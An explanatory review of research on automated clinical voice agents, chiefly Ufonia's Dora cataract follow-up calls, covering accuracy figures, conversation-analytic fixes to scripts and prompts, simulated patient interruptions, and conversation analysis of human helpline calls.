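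Better labels clearly helped, and they also improved results on three outside collections of recordings. But 0.68 is too low for a tool that tells patients which condition they have. The study also has no separate category for functional memory disorder, the diagnosis the original signs were meant to identify. The 2025 paper describes CognoSpeak as able to distinguish cognitive decline from memory problems caused by depression or anxiety, but its experiments compared patients only with healthy volunteers.

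*CcHAT* claims that performance doesn't drop significantly across accents and backgrounds. But the October 2026 study left out multilingual participants because, in the team's recent work, AI systems weren't reliable enough at detecting cognitive decline in their speech. Before a clinic uses CognoMemory to decide who sees a neurologist, it should ask for separate error rates for multilingual patients and for people with functional memory disorder.

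## Scripted automated calls after cataract surgery

Dora, developed by the Oxford start-up Ufonia, is a telephone agent that rings patients a few weeks after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and recommends whether a clinician should follow up. Its recommendation can determine whether a patient has any more contact with the hospital, whereas the Sheffield virtual doctor only collects speech for others to analyse. Researchers have used calls with real patients both to measure Dora's accuracy and to analyse its conversations turn by turn.

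A cataract operation replaces the eye's cloudy lens with an artificial one. It is the most common operation in the UK, and complications are rare, so most patients need no treatment at their follow-up appointments.

In the scripted version of Dora, a designer writes each turn in advance. Software transcribes the patient's answer, interprets it and selects the next line, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes Dora's English-language NHS calls as still following fixed rules. The calls cover redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the view), and an algorithm turns the answers into a "Pass" or "Fail" for a clinician to review. Ufonia, which makes Dora, has also developed a version in which a language model writes the turns.

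### The 2024 evaluation

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version, Dora R1, at hospital trusts in Oxford and London (Imperial). Of the 767 suitable patients invited, 225 agreed to take part, and the analysis included 202. Dora rang them an average of 29 days after surgery, in addition to their usual care.

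An ophthalmologist listened to each call live and could take over. The ophthalmologist judged, without seeing Dora's decisions, whether each symptom mattered clinically and whether the patient needed further review. The researchers treated these judgments as correct and measured Dora against them. The patient counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and confidence intervals.

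| Decision | Patients affected, according to the ophthalmologist | Of these, identified by Dora | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missing for Dora | Missing for the ophthalmologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 2 | 2 | 100% | 99% | 8 | 1 |
| Pain | 7 | 7 | 100% | 98% | 10 | 0 |
| Vision problem | 12 | 8 | 67% | 100% | 12 | 4 |
| New floaters | 23 | 20 | 87% | 100% | 11 | 3 |
| Flashing lights | 18 | 18 | 100% | 99% | 6 | 2 |
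| Needs further review | 64 | 60 | 94% | 86% | 4 | 4 |

Dora couldn't hear or understand the answer to 47 of the 995 symptom questions, and the ophthalmologists couldn't for ten, so those symptom decisions are missing. The accuracy figures leave out Dora's 47, so its error rate of 1.3% (12 errors in 948 symptom decisions) covers only the answers it could use. When Meinert and colleagues replaced the missing decisions with statistical estimates, the results were similar but slightly worse for vision problems and floaters.

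Dora would have discharged four patients whom the ophthalmologist wanted to review. A clinician called all four back and found that none needed further review. That is a good result, but the sample is very small. Even if half of all such patients needed further review, there would be a one in 16 chance that none in a sample of four did.

Dora also recommended review for 18 patients whom the ophthalmologist would have discharged. Its designers had chosen to err towards review. Most of the disagreements came from misunderstood answers or transcription errors, especially when a patient combined a positive and a negative, as in "no, yes". The patient might have changed their mind, or might have been answering two parts of a question in turn. A recording would help to tell these apart, and only the two-part question would be a fault in the script.

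### Two listeners on the same call

The ophthalmologist heard the same questions and answers as Dora, so their agreement shows that Dora interpreted the answers much as a doctor would. It doesn't show that Dora asked the right questions or that patients described what was wrong. If a question fails to bring out a symptom, Dora and the ophthalmologist will probably both miss it.

The researchers partly dealt with this by checking hospital records for three months after surgery. Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, 11 (9%) had an unexpected change in their treatment or follow-up. The ophthalmologist would have discharged all 11 too. Most had a few inflammatory cells in the eye, which doctors often leave untreated. These patients had no symptoms, so even a perfect phone call would not have found the cells.

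Ten of the 11 changes came from planned appointments. Seven were among 37 Imperial patients, all of whom had an appointment, and three were among 80 Oxford patients, only about half of whom did. The records therefore probably undercount minor problems at Oxford. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, a study of a Dutch version of Dora, had the same limitation. At four weeks, face-to-face appointments revealed clinical issues in four patients without symptoms, which both Dora and the clinician reviewing its calls had missed.

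A more serious gap is that nobody in the English study had endophthalmitis, a dangerous infection inside the eye, or a detached retina. These are the complications a hospital would most want a follow-up call to catch, and the study can't show whether Dora would. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, reasonably concludes that the results justify further clinical evaluation but don't establish that calls can replace appointments everywhere.

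Each hospital also had only one ophthalmologist making the judgments, and both doctors listed Ufonia as an employer or affiliation. They couldn't see Dora's decisions, which reduces the risk of bias, but a second doctor at each site with no connection to Ufonia would have made the comparison stronger.

### Completion, cost and interviews

Dora completed 195 of 202 calls (96.5%) without a person taking over. The average call took 7 minutes 25 seconds. The completion rate excludes 12 recruits who didn't pick up the phone. Counting them lowers it to 195 of 214, or 91%. The study also excluded people with hearing impairment or cognitive difficulties and people who didn't speak fluent English, so a hospital that called everyone should expect a lower rate.

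The cost comparison covers only Imperial, where patients normally return for a face-to-face appointment. Staff costs were £46.96 per patient for those appointments and £11.78 with Dora, a saving of £35.18. Dora still leaves some staff costs because 55 of the 92 patients it rang would need a ten-minute call from a nurse. Dora had recommended review for 45 of them and had not completed its call with the other ten. Eleven patients would also need an appointment.

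The £35.18 excludes the cost of Dora itself, so a hospital saves money only if it pays less than this for Dora per patient. At Oxford, patients don't normally return to the hospital after routine surgery, so Dora is an extra check there rather than a cheaper substitute for a visit. Oxford evidently found the check worthwhile, since one of the lead investigators says in Newcastle University's *Meet Dr Dora* (2024) that the hospital has made an updated version its default for thousands of patients.

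In interviews, 20 patients were mostly neutral or positive about Dora, and almost all were willing to use it again. One said it gave them time "to take a breath", without worrying that the doctor was busy. But around half were concerned about using it for patients with complications, and some missed having a "two-way exchange". According to the trial's protocol, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, patients would be able to ask Dora when they could drive, swim or stop their eye drops.

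One autistic participant was extremely distressed by the call because they couldn't ask the questions they needed to make sense of it. Patients rated their likelihood of recommending Dora at 8.59 out of 10 on average, a figure that one such experience would barely change. They gave the rating during the call itself, when some may have been reluctant to criticise it.

The 67% sensitivity for vision problems is the clearest case of an outcome figure leading researchers to a fault in the conversation. After reading the transcripts, Meinert and colleagues concluded that a yes/no question may have made it hard for patients to describe subtle changes in their sight. For example, a patient with excellent distance vision who can no longer read a menu has no obvious one-word answer. Ufonia could not change the algorithm during the study but has since updated this part of it.

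### How Dora opened its calls

Conversation analysts at Newcastle University began working with Ufonia in spring 2022. Brandt, Hazel and Sideridou write in *Designing conversations for the digital age* that the company wanted help with repair, but that they soon turned to the openings of calls, where a service can win or lose a caller's cooperation. They analysed calls between Dora and testers, Dora and patients, and human clinicians and patients, according to Newcastle University's *Designing Conversational AI for Automated Healthcare Consultations*.

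At the start of the call, Dora has to greet the patient, identify itself, check that it is speaking to the right person and explain why it is calling. Brandt and colleagues found that its script didn't reflect how clinicians do these things. The designers had written the script from their own sense of how people talk, as conversation designers generally do, without studying recordings of clinicians doing the job that Dora was taking over. The analysts compare this to the "hallucinations" of language models, since a designer can imagine features that don't occur in real conversations and leave out ones that do.

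*Educating Dora* (Brandt, Hazel and colleagues, 2024) compares how patients answered Dora and clinicians. It argues that patients adjusted how they took turns during the call because Dora didn't behave as they expected from similar calls. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that patients gave Dora much shorter answers than they gave clinicians, and took longer to give them.

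They illustrate this with ten openings from an earlier version of Dora, in which it asks how the patient is feeling or doing today. In eight of them, the patient pauses for 1.0 to 1.8 seconds and then gives a brief answer, usually some version of "good". If a friend paused that long before saying "good", most people would suspect that something was wrong. But most of these patients pause, so the silence reveals little about how a particular patient feels. An auditor therefore needs to know how long patients normally take to answer a given agent before treating a pause as a sign of trouble.

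*Educating Dora* attributes the short, late answers to patients' limited trust in the system to follow the normal rules of conversation. Patients may also have been waiting to see whether Dora had finished. In one of the ten openings, Dora asks how the patient is feeling today, pauses for 0.2 seconds and adds "overall". In another, it pauses for 0.3 seconds before adding the patient's name. Delays on the line could also account for some of the silence. Hazel and colleagues chose the extracts as typical examples rather than at random, so the extracts can't show how often each pattern occurred.

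The opening also affects whether Dora completes the call. Of the seven incomplete calls in the 2024 evaluation, three ended while Dora was still checking the patient's identity, before it asked about any symptoms. Seven calls are too few to show that openings are the main cause of failure, but a hospital could easily check this in a log of several thousand calls.

### The cataract question

The best-documented fault in Dora's script is in a question it asked patients after cataract surgery. The question looked fine on the page, but Brandt and colleagues report that the speech synthesiser turned a comma into a pause within the turn, a full stop into a longer pause after a falling tone, and a question mark into a pause after a rising tone. As a result, Dora sounded as though it might have finished speaking at two points before the question was complete.

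This invented question shows the effect, with pauses in seconds.

| Version | Script | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | `Thinking about your eye. Have you had any pain? Since the operation.` | `Thinking about your eye. (0.6) Have you had any pain? (0.5) Since the operation.` |
| Rewritten | `Since the operation have you had any pain in your eye?` | `Since the operation have you had any pain in your eye?` |

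In the first version, a patient has good reason to answer after "pain?", because the grammar, tone and pause all suggest it is their turn, but the designer has planned for an answer only after "operation". The rewritten version moves the time phrase to the front, where it can't sound like the end of a question. It also omits the comma that an editor might put after "operation", because the synthesiser would pause there.

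In the real call that Brandt and colleagues analysed, the patient did answer early, with these results.

| Step | What the patient and Dora did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dora reached a point where its question could have been complete. |
| 2 | The patient answered, just as Dora added another phrase to the question. |
| 3 | The system did not detect the answer, because it overlapped Dora's speech. |
| 4 | The patient repeated the answer. |
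| 5 | After a long delay, Dora acknowledged it. |
| 6 | The patient answered a third time, overlapping the start of Dora's next question. |

The patient acted reasonably at every step. People normally answer at a point of possible completion, and it is sensible to repeat an answer that got no response. The third attempt may have been the most disruptive, because it came after Dora had already accepted the answer and it overlapped a new question. If the system had picked up a stray "no" at that point, it could have treated it as the answer to the new question, though Brandt and colleagues don't report that this happened.

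The robot Pepper also missed early answers, but most patients learned to wait for its blue bar before answering. Patients on the phone have only the sound of the voice to go by, and Dora's voice signalled the end of the question too soon.

The analysts adjusted the question's punctuation and wording until the synthesiser no longer produced a misleading cue to answer. They report that the new version made such clashes less likely, and show an exchange in which a patient answers the revised question. They don't say how many patients talked over Dora before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their explanation is still convincing, because the transcript shows each step from the punctuation to the missed answer.

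### Which figures would register the trouble

This call may not have been one of the 202 in the 2024 evaluation, so those results can't show how common the problem was. But the effect of a call like this on the same metrics would depend predictably on what Dora finally recorded.

| Metric | If Dora records the right answer in the end | If Dora records no answer or the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Success | Still a success, unless the call breaks off |
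| Missing answers | No effect | One more, if Dora records nothing |
| Sensitivity and specificity | No effect | A wrong answer can count as an error, but a missing one drops out of the symptom figures |
| Call length | A few seconds longer | A few seconds longer |
| Staff cost | No effect | About £10 if a nurse has to ring back unnecessarily |
| Satisfaction | Lower only if the patient minds and says so | Lower only if the patient minds and says so |

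When the repeated answer eventually gets through, call length is the only measure here certain to change. But nobody would notice a few extra seconds, because call lengths in the evaluation typically differed from the average by about two minutes. Of the figures the evaluation reported, the number of missing answers is probably the most useful warning. A question with far more missing answers than the others would be a good place to start listening.

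Treating a missing answer as a possible problem, as the Dutch version of Dora does, protects the patient but makes the fault harder to recognise, because a missed answer from a patient who is well becomes a false alarm. The Dutch researchers acknowledge that this rule may have lowered their specificity. An auditor looking only at the specificity figure might blame an overcautious algorithm for false alarms that were caused by a badly placed full stop.

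Satisfaction ratings may be particularly unreliable for patients who speak English as a second language. Brandt and Hazel (2024), in *Towards interculturally adaptive conversational AI*, cite research on voice assistants in which native speakers blamed the device when something went wrong, while second-language speakers blamed their own English. A patient who has to answer a question three times and blames their own English has little reason to give Dora a low score.

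This problem is easy to find in a recording. Software could list the places where both sides spoke at once and where the patient gave the same answer twice in a row. A person could then listen to those places and check whether they cluster around particular questions. The recording must capture the patient's voice while Dora is talking. A log of what the speech recogniser detected would leave out the first answer in the cataract call.

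### CADENCE and the evidence for it

The analysts turned their work with Ufonia into a method for designers called CADENCE (Conversation Analytic Design for Enhanced Natural Conversation Experience). Their work on Dora went roughly as follows.

1. Analyse recordings of the agent's calls to find where the conversation goes wrong.
2. Compare those parts with recordings of people doing the same job.
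3. Rewrite the agent's turns, taking into account how the synthesiser will say them.
4. Record new calls and check whether the trouble has gone.

The analysts added the comparison with people to their original plan after they realised how little the design process relied on real conversations. In *From Writing Dialogue to Designing Conversation*, Brandt, Hazel and colleagues (2023) argue that the design of any voice interface should start from recordings of natural talk, preferably in the setting where the interface will be used. They call the third step "text-to-talk" because the script is a set of codes for producing speech and need not read well on the page.

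The evidence that CADENCE finds faults in automated calls is stronger than the evidence that it improves them. The cataract question shows that close analysis can trace a fault to a particular piece of punctuation, which an accuracy figure could not have done. The work on openings shows that a script can differ from clinicians' practice without its writers realising. But none of this establishes that agents designed with CADENCE record more correct answers, miss fewer complications or need fewer calls from nurses. The analysts have taught the method in workshops for designers, including at Google in London, which is evidence of interest from the industry.

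Ufonia could test a rewritten question in a small trial that randomly gives patients either the old or the new wording, as Heritage and colleagues did with "something else". If 20% of patients talk over the old wording and 5% talk over the new one, a trial with about 75 calls for each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the new wording makes Dora safer would take far more calls, because Dora missed only four of the 64 patients who needed review in the 2024 evaluation.

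Brandt and Hazel acknowledge that starting from recordings of people also has a limit. The right way to greet somebody or ask about their health differs between communities, so an agent modelled on one community's calls will work more smoothly for that community than for others. The 2024 evaluation can't show how much this matters for Dora, because it excluded people who didn't speak fluent English. To use CADENCE for all its patients, a hospital would need recordings of its clinicians talking to the people the study excluded.

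## Automated follow-up calls when a language model writes the turns

A designer wrote every line of the scripted Dora, so the analysts could trace a missed answer to one full stop. Designers who use a language model instead write a prompt, a set of instructions the model follows to compose each turn. Brandt and colleagues report that companies began building language models into conversational agents at the end of 2023, and that some of their findings about scripts already needed adapting. Designers can no longer fix a question by moving a comma, because the model may word it differently on the next call. An auditor has to check many calls to see whether an instruction had the intended effect.

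The evidence on the newer Dora comes from real patients, testers, workshop volunteers and simulated patients. Ufonia took part in nearly all of the research.

Ufonia's automated caller, Dora, still transcribes what the patient says and speaks through a synthesiser, but a language model now reads the transcript and writes the reply. Some fixed rules remain, according to the conference listing *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (AI Engineer, 2026), which also gives Ufonia's count of more than 165,000 patient interactions by April 2026.

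### "How are you doing today?"

Hazel and colleagues compared how people answered an opening question from earlier and later versions of Dora in calls after cataract surgery. The earlier answers include "good", "i'm okay" and "feeling better". The later ones include "not too bad at all. thank you?" and "okay. apart from dry eyes?" One person told Dora "I'm absolutely fine thank you?" and then asked "how are you".

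Counting features across all 17 printed extracts gives this comparison.

| Feature | Earlier version (10 extracts) | Later version (7 extracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient says thank you | 1 | 6 |
| Patient asks how Dora is | 0 | 1 |
| Answer includes a rising tone | 0 | 7 |
| Patient names a symptom | 0 | 1 |
| Dora asks how the patient is "feeling" rather than "doing" | 8 of 10 | 0 of the 3 that show the question |
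| Average silence before the answer | 1.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds, in the same 3 |

When patients thank Dora for asking how they are, they treat the question as friendly interest. People don't usually thank a nurse for asking whether their eye is red, because the nurse needs to know. When patients ask Dora "how are you?" in return, they complete the exchange that Schegloff found at the start of ordinary telephone calls, and they treat Dora as someone who might be well or unwell.

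A patient's answer that ends on a falling or level tone sounds finished, like an entry on a form. A rising tone can leave the exchange open for the other side to say more. Hazel and colleagues conclude that patients increasingly spoke to Dora as they would to a person, which allows them to experience the call as empathetic, but the researchers don't claim that Dora produces empathy.

### Other explanations for the warmer answers

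The silences don't fit this account well. *Educating Dora* attributed late answers to limited trust. If people trusted the later version more, they should have answered it sooner, but the three later silences are 1.2, 1.7 and 1.7 seconds. These give no sign that delays shrank, though three are too few to show that delays grew.

*Everything Counts* offers a possible reason. It compares museum visitors talking to the robot Pepper in 2022 with people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025. In both settings, people organised their talk around the risk that anything they said might trigger a response. Both systems appear to have relied on silence to decide when a person had finished, so even an "uh huh" followed by a pause could start a new turn. A language model improves what such an agent says but not its timing. Patients who have learned to be careful with machines may therefore wait as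 long as before.

The wording of the question also changed. After an operation, "how are you feeling today" can sound like a question about the eye, while "how are you doing today" is closer to a greeting. The only earlier patient who says thank you was asked "how are you doing today", followed by the patient's name. In the five extracts that show a "doing" question, one of the two earlier patients and two of the three later ones thank Dora. Much of the difference in the table could therefore come from changing one word. Hazel and colleagues note that the wording varied within the earlier calls but don't consider it as a reason for the change between versions.

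The new voice, which the researchers describe as more natural in timing and tone, seems a more likely explanation for these particular answers than the language model. Dora asks almost the same question in both versions, and asks it early in the call, before the patient has had much chance to notice more responsive replies. But Hazel and colleagues acknowledge that the voice, the delay before Dora's replies, the model and the prompts all changed together, so they can't say which one mattered. Ufonia could separate the effects of voice and wording by randomly assigning patients the old or new voice and the word "feeling" or "doing", and it makes enough calls that this wouldn't take long.

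The two sets of calls probably also come from different countries. Brandt and colleagues studied the earlier system with NHS patients, whereas Hazel and colleagues say their new findings come from clinical trials in North America. According to AI Engineer, the first US trial call took place in late 2025 at Dell Medical School in Texas. Hazel and colleagues don't give a country for each extract, and "not too bad at all" sounds at least as British as American. But if many of the later speakers are American, they may be following a local habit, since people in US shops routinely exchange "how are you doing today" and "great, thank you" without meaning much by it.

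The recordings also mix patients with testers, and the transcripts label both as patients. A tester who hasn't just had an eye operation has less to report and more reason to play along by asking how Dora is.

Individual habits could account for some of the rising tones. In an abstract in the University of Surrey's *Provisional Programme for Workshop HUMIC* (2026), Štefan Beňuš describes 15 older adults who did speech tasks first with a human assistant and then with a humanoid robot. Their pitch patterns stayed largely the same, and the differences between individuals mattered more. The study has limited bearing on follow-up calls because describing a picture differs from answering a greeting, and everyone met the human first. Still, the result is a reason to compare the same people talking to both versions of Dora before attributing a change in tone to the software.

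Hazel and colleagues also picked the later extracts as typical examples, so six thank-yous out of seven is not an estimate of how many patients thank Dora. The setting was also easy, since most patients were recovering and all the trial patients would see a clinician afterwards. The researchers warn that the pattern may not hold in cancer care, mental health triage or emergency calls.

### Short answers in 2,000 calls

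A much larger set of calls suggests that patients' replies to Dora are still mostly brief. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) examined 2,073 follow-up calls from Ufonia's deployed agent and found that about 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long. Short turns dominated throughout the calls.

This doesn't contradict the extracts, because "no" is an adequate answer to a question about flashing lights. The researchers give no equivalent figure for the scripted version or for human clinicians, so this count can't show whether answers have become longer. It does show that a warm answer to the opening question doesn't reliably predict how the rest of the call will sound.

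With answers this short, tone carries much of the meaning. Patients in two of the calls answered "Some of the time", and the annotators judged one frustrated and the other not. Dora's language model can't make that distinction because it receives only the transcript. The rising tone that Hazel and colleagues analyse doesn't reach the model either, except perhaps as a question mark.

Michael and colleagues tested whether five AI models could detect frustration in 714 turns from 30 calls. People had labelled 39 of the one-word turns as frustrated. From transcripts, each model found only three or four of them. One model found 23 when it was given the audio and told to attend to how the words were spoken, but it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns that weren't frustrated. A newer model from the same company found four from audio.

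The researchers looked for calls with low satisfaction ratings or complaints about talking to a machine, so these figures don't show how often patients get frustrated. A single annotator labelled 24 of the 30 calls. The result is still a reason to be wary of auditing from text alone, since a patient's irritated "no" and cheerful "no" look the same in a transcript.

### Fracture-clinic calls and the patient workshop

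Brandt and Hazel's second project with Ufonia, which Newcastle University says ran from 2024 to 2026, applied their method to Dora's prompts. Brandt's abstract for the Surrey workshop describes the steps. The team first analysed calls between human clinicians and patients of a fracture liaison service, which follows up people who have broken a bone to help prevent another break. They identified how clinicians built rapport, supported patients and showed empathy, then rewrote the prompts to include those practices. The next step was to analyse trial calls to see whether patients responded to Dora's versions as supportive.

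Basing instructions on recordings is a better starting point than telling a model to "be empathetic", which doesn't specify what the model should do. For example, an instruction could require Dora to acknowledge a patient's mention of a fall before asking the next question. An auditor could then check whether Dora did so and how the patient replied.

Brandt's preliminary finding is that patients treat empathy as the product of specific supportive things a speaker does. He leaves open whether those things work the same way when an AI system does them. They may not, since a clinician who says "that must have been frightening" to a patient who has fallen is believable partly because she could fall too.

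The team also tested Dora on volunteers before the planned trial. In another abstract in the Surrey programme, Kate Preston reports on a workshop with 16 members of a patient involvement group for rheumatology research at University College London Hospital. Each took two simulated calls, one assessing their fracture risk and one checking how they were getting on with treatment. The researchers analysed the discussions afterwards, and engineers went through the call logs.

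Participants generally liked the idea and valued not being hurried. Some found Dora natural, while others called it robotic or said it lacked empathy. The team also found that Dora needed to handle interruptions better and repeat itself less. Participants wanted clinicians to keep overseeing the system and patients to be able to speak to a clinician.

Sixteen research volunteers can find faults, but they can't show what most patients would think. They were also acting out calls with nothing at stake. The University of Surrey's *Workshop Report HUMIC* (2026) makes a related point about empathy, that designers must understand the needs of particular groups of users, especially vulnerable ones, as well as the phrases people use.

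### When patients interrupt

*When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study of how agents handle interruptions, began with a review of 35 real cataract calls from a deployed agent. In 20 of them, the patient and the agent talked over each other at least once while the agent was asking about symptoms, answering a question or summing up.

One of these real calls has the same problem as the cataract question in Dora's old script. The agent asks "are you experiencing any pain in your eye" with a falling tone, pauses for 0.2 seconds and adds "or is it feeling pretty comfortable". The patient says "no" while the agent is saying "pretty". The patient almost certainly means there is no pain, but a system that treats the "no" as an answer to the last part of the question could record that the eye isn't comfortable.

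The researchers then simulated interruptions in text. One AI model decided whether the patient should interrupt, another chose the word at which to cut the agent off, and a third wrote what the patient said. The agent received only the part of its turn that it had "spoken". The researchers ran 1,360 simulated conversations using four language models that respond fast enough for telephone calls.

An agent failed if it never asked its full question about redness, or if it left out any of three points of advice about sensitivity to light: some sensitivity is normal, a red and painful eye needs checking, and sunglasses help. The table gives the share of interrupted conversations in which each model failed. The last column shows how many of the 27 overlaps in the real calls were of the same kind.

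| What the patient does | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Real overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "no" before the redness question is complete | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% | 7 |
| Cuts off the redness question to raise another symptom | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% | 1 |
| Says "okay, thanks" partway through the advice | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% | 1 |
| Cuts off the advice to ask about something else | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

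The models rarely failed without an interruption. The last row is the most worrying, because the agent answered the new question and never returned to the warning about a red and painful eye. A stronger prompt telling the models to resume after an interruption barely helped. Three models still failed all ten conversations, and Gemini failed nine.

Politeness affected the models differently. When the simulated patient said "Sorry to interrupt" before raising another symptom, Gemini's failure rate on the redness question fell from 67% to zero, but GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60% to 77%.

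Ellis and colleagues suggest keeping a separate list of the questions the agent has to ask and the advice it has to give before ending the call. A scripted agent keeps track of its place in the script by design. The study tested language models guided by prompts, so its failure rates may not apply to the complete Dora system, which has fixed rules.

The four simulated situations match only ten of the 27 overlaps in the real calls. The simulation left out the most common kind, with 14 cases, in which a patient answered after the first part of a longer question about symptoms. The figures in the top row may also overstate the danger. A patient who recognises a question about redness from its first few words and says "no" has probably answered it, even though the agent counts as having failed.

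Text also leaves out the falling tone, the short pause and the timing of the "no" that made the real overlap about eye pain confusing. It has no line delays or speech recognition errors. Two annotators judged 72 of 74 simulated interruptions believable, but believable interruptions aren't necessarily typical. All the simulated patients spoke English and had the same basic personality, so the study provides no evidence about people who interrupt because they are anxious or hard of hearing. Measuring how often interruptions lead to missed symptoms requires real calls.

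### Whether Dora should sound social

Brandt and Hazel have argued against giving agents personas, the invented characters that companies often match to their brands. Brandt and colleagues write that developers should design these systems as plain tools that don't claim to think or feel. One practical reason is that users may otherwise assume the system is more capable than it is. But they expected the industry to keep making agents seem human, so they offered to help designers include signs of empathy naturally and ethically where appropriate.

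The two positions are partly compatible. An agent can ask questions in a sensible order, pause in the right places and acknowledge bad news without pretending to have a character. The objection to personas is harder to reconcile with treating a patient's "how are you" as a sign of progress. A patient who asks this may have started to misjudge what the machine is, which is the danger Brandt and Hazel described.

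They may also just be polite. In an abstract in the Surrey programme, Matthew Galbraith reports that 200 English speakers rated uses of "huh?" in storyboards of conversations with machines. They found it about as natural as other wording when it was used to request a repetition, but less natural when it was used to request confirmation. People apparently don't apply every human convention to machines, so one "how are you" is weak evidence that a patient has mistaken Dora for something like a person.

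The best argument for making Dora more sociable is that one patient said "okay. apart from dry eyes?", reporting a symptom before Dora had asked about any. Earlier patients may not have mentioned such details because they expected the system to handle only simple answers. The University of Surrey also found that patients liked friendliness in the chatbot Asa but did not like blurred boundaries between human and AI.

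But sounding sociable could make the opening question less useful clinically. People routinely answer "how are you" with "fine, thank you" when they are not fine, because they take it as a greeting. Six of the seven later answers take this form, and the one that mentions dry eyes contains no thanks. This does little harm if Dora then asks about each symptom and doesn't treat "fine" as medical information.

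A more serious risk is that a warm voice leads patients to expect abilities that Dora lacks. A patient might say "I'm all right" in a worried tone and expect Dora to notice, as a nurse probably would, but the language model receives only the words. None of the studies of Dora asked patients what they thought it could hear. Ufonia could ask patients this after calls with a plainer version and a more sociable one, and compare the answers. It should also count how many symptoms patients volunteer to each version and how many of those Dora follows up, because mentioning dry eyes doesn't help a patient if Dora ignores the symptom in its next turn.

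## Helpline calls answered by people, voice bots and crisis chatbots

Most patients Dora calls are recovering well, so failing to detect a worried tone will usually do little harm. People who contact helplines are often frightened or in tears, and what the call-taker says next can determine whether they stay on the line. Conversation analysts have studied human call-takers at such moments since Sacks's suicide-line recordings. The closest automated case is a Russian telephone bot that handled enquiries about documents and water meters. Both sets of evidence come from real callers, but there is much less evidence on crisis chatbots.

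### Advice that callers resist

Hepburn, Wilkinson and Butler's *Intervening with Conversation Analysis in Telephone Helpline Services* draws together research on British and Australian helplines. One belongs to the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity whose officers decide whether to refer a caller's concern to social services. When the calls were recorded, officers referred fewer than one in five. They generally offered the other callers advice, which callers resisted in around a third of calls. These callers had typically rung to get somebody to intervene and hadn't asked for advice.

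One mother wanted social services to take her disruptive daughter into care. The helpline officer suggested she take some leave from work to spend time with the girl. The mother replied that she had just started the job and was taking on a mortgage. The officer said that "at the end of the day" it was about priorities, "isn't it", and that the daughter had to come first. Stock phrases like "at the end of the day" are hard to dispute, and by adding "isn't it", the officer treated the mother as if she already agreed. She kept objecting, but by the end of the call she had agreed to sign up for a local family therapy group.

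Hepburn and colleagues credit the officer's persistence and skill. But a tired caller may also agree just to get off the phone, and the recording can't show whether the family ever went.

Kids Helpline, an Australian service for children and young people, tries to help callers find their own solutions. Its counsellors often put suggestions as questions, such as "Could you talk to Gary about your concerns?" or "have you ever talked to anyone about that stuff?" A child can answer no to either without openly rejecting advice. At other times the counsellors were more direct. One gave a girl words to use when her mother unloaded problems on her, including "I'm not your counsellor", and asked if she would be able to say that. After 1.3 seconds the girl said yes, saying she was already quite cruel to her mother.

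An auditor who identified advice by its grammar would wrongly pass the questions as neutral, when they push the child towards a course of action, and would wrongly fail the script, which put into words an attitude the girl had already expressed.

In *A Conversation Analytic Examination of Cancer Helpline Talk*, Woods (2016) studied 99 recorded calls to the charity Macmillan's helpline. Most callers volunteered at least two concerns, some of which were outside the call-handlers' expertise. A bot that assigns each call to one topic would have to keep checking for others.

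### Rules about what call-takers may say

Compassion in Dying, a British charity, advises people on end-of-life choices. Callers often ask about Dignitas, which runs an assisted-suicide clinic in Switzerland. Assisting a suicide is illegal in England and Wales, so the charity adopted a policy of giving no information about the clinic.

In one call that Hepburn and colleagues reproduce, the call-taker says "we're not able to" supply that kind of information. The caller accepts this at once and asks who could. The call-taker says he doesn't know how to get it and apologises. The caller says that she isn't blaming him, but that she dislikes the implication that she is doing something wrong and thinks people should discuss the subject more openly.

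The call-taker followed the policy, but his second answer went wrong because an adviser on end-of-life matters plainly knows where to find Dignitas, and the caller could reasonably assume so. Wilkinson, who studied more than 200 of the charity's calls, recommended that call-takers show they understand the request, for instance by saying that many people feel that way, and then explain the law simply. This advice comes from comparing calls that alienated the caller with calls that didn't, and no trial has tested it. Still, it is a more useful target for chatbot designers than the refusal rate, because a chatbot can also refuse correctly and leave the person feeling accused.

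Nurses on an Australian child health line faced a similar restriction. They couldn't give medical advice, but parents kept asking for it. One solution was to treat the problem as a matter of parenting or child development, which they could discuss with authority. This keeps the call going, but a parent whose child is ill may not notice that the nurse has answered a different question.

The data a helpline collects about its callers depends on how call-takers ask for it. At one health charity, a volunteer asked "what is your ethnicity" just after a caller had described finally getting a diagnosis, and the caller replied "I beg your pardon". Other volunteers skipped the question or guessed the answer, saying "I presume you're White British". Wilkinson suggested giving a short warning, such as "Just before you go, may I ask you one or two questions", and then asking a standard question. An automated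 agent would at least ask every caller in the same words.

### Callers who cry

Extended crying occurred in 10% of an early set of 140 NSPCC calls. Hepburn and colleagues describe crying by its sounds, such as sniffs, sobs, whispering, a trembling or higher voice and audible breaths. These sounds can replace words altogether.

A father rang about an attack on his son and began to cry as he described it. The officer, who needed the details to pass on, told him to take his time, offered him a break and, after more sobbing, said that it was very hard "when they're not there with you isn't it". The officer tried twice more to comfort him before the father could continue.

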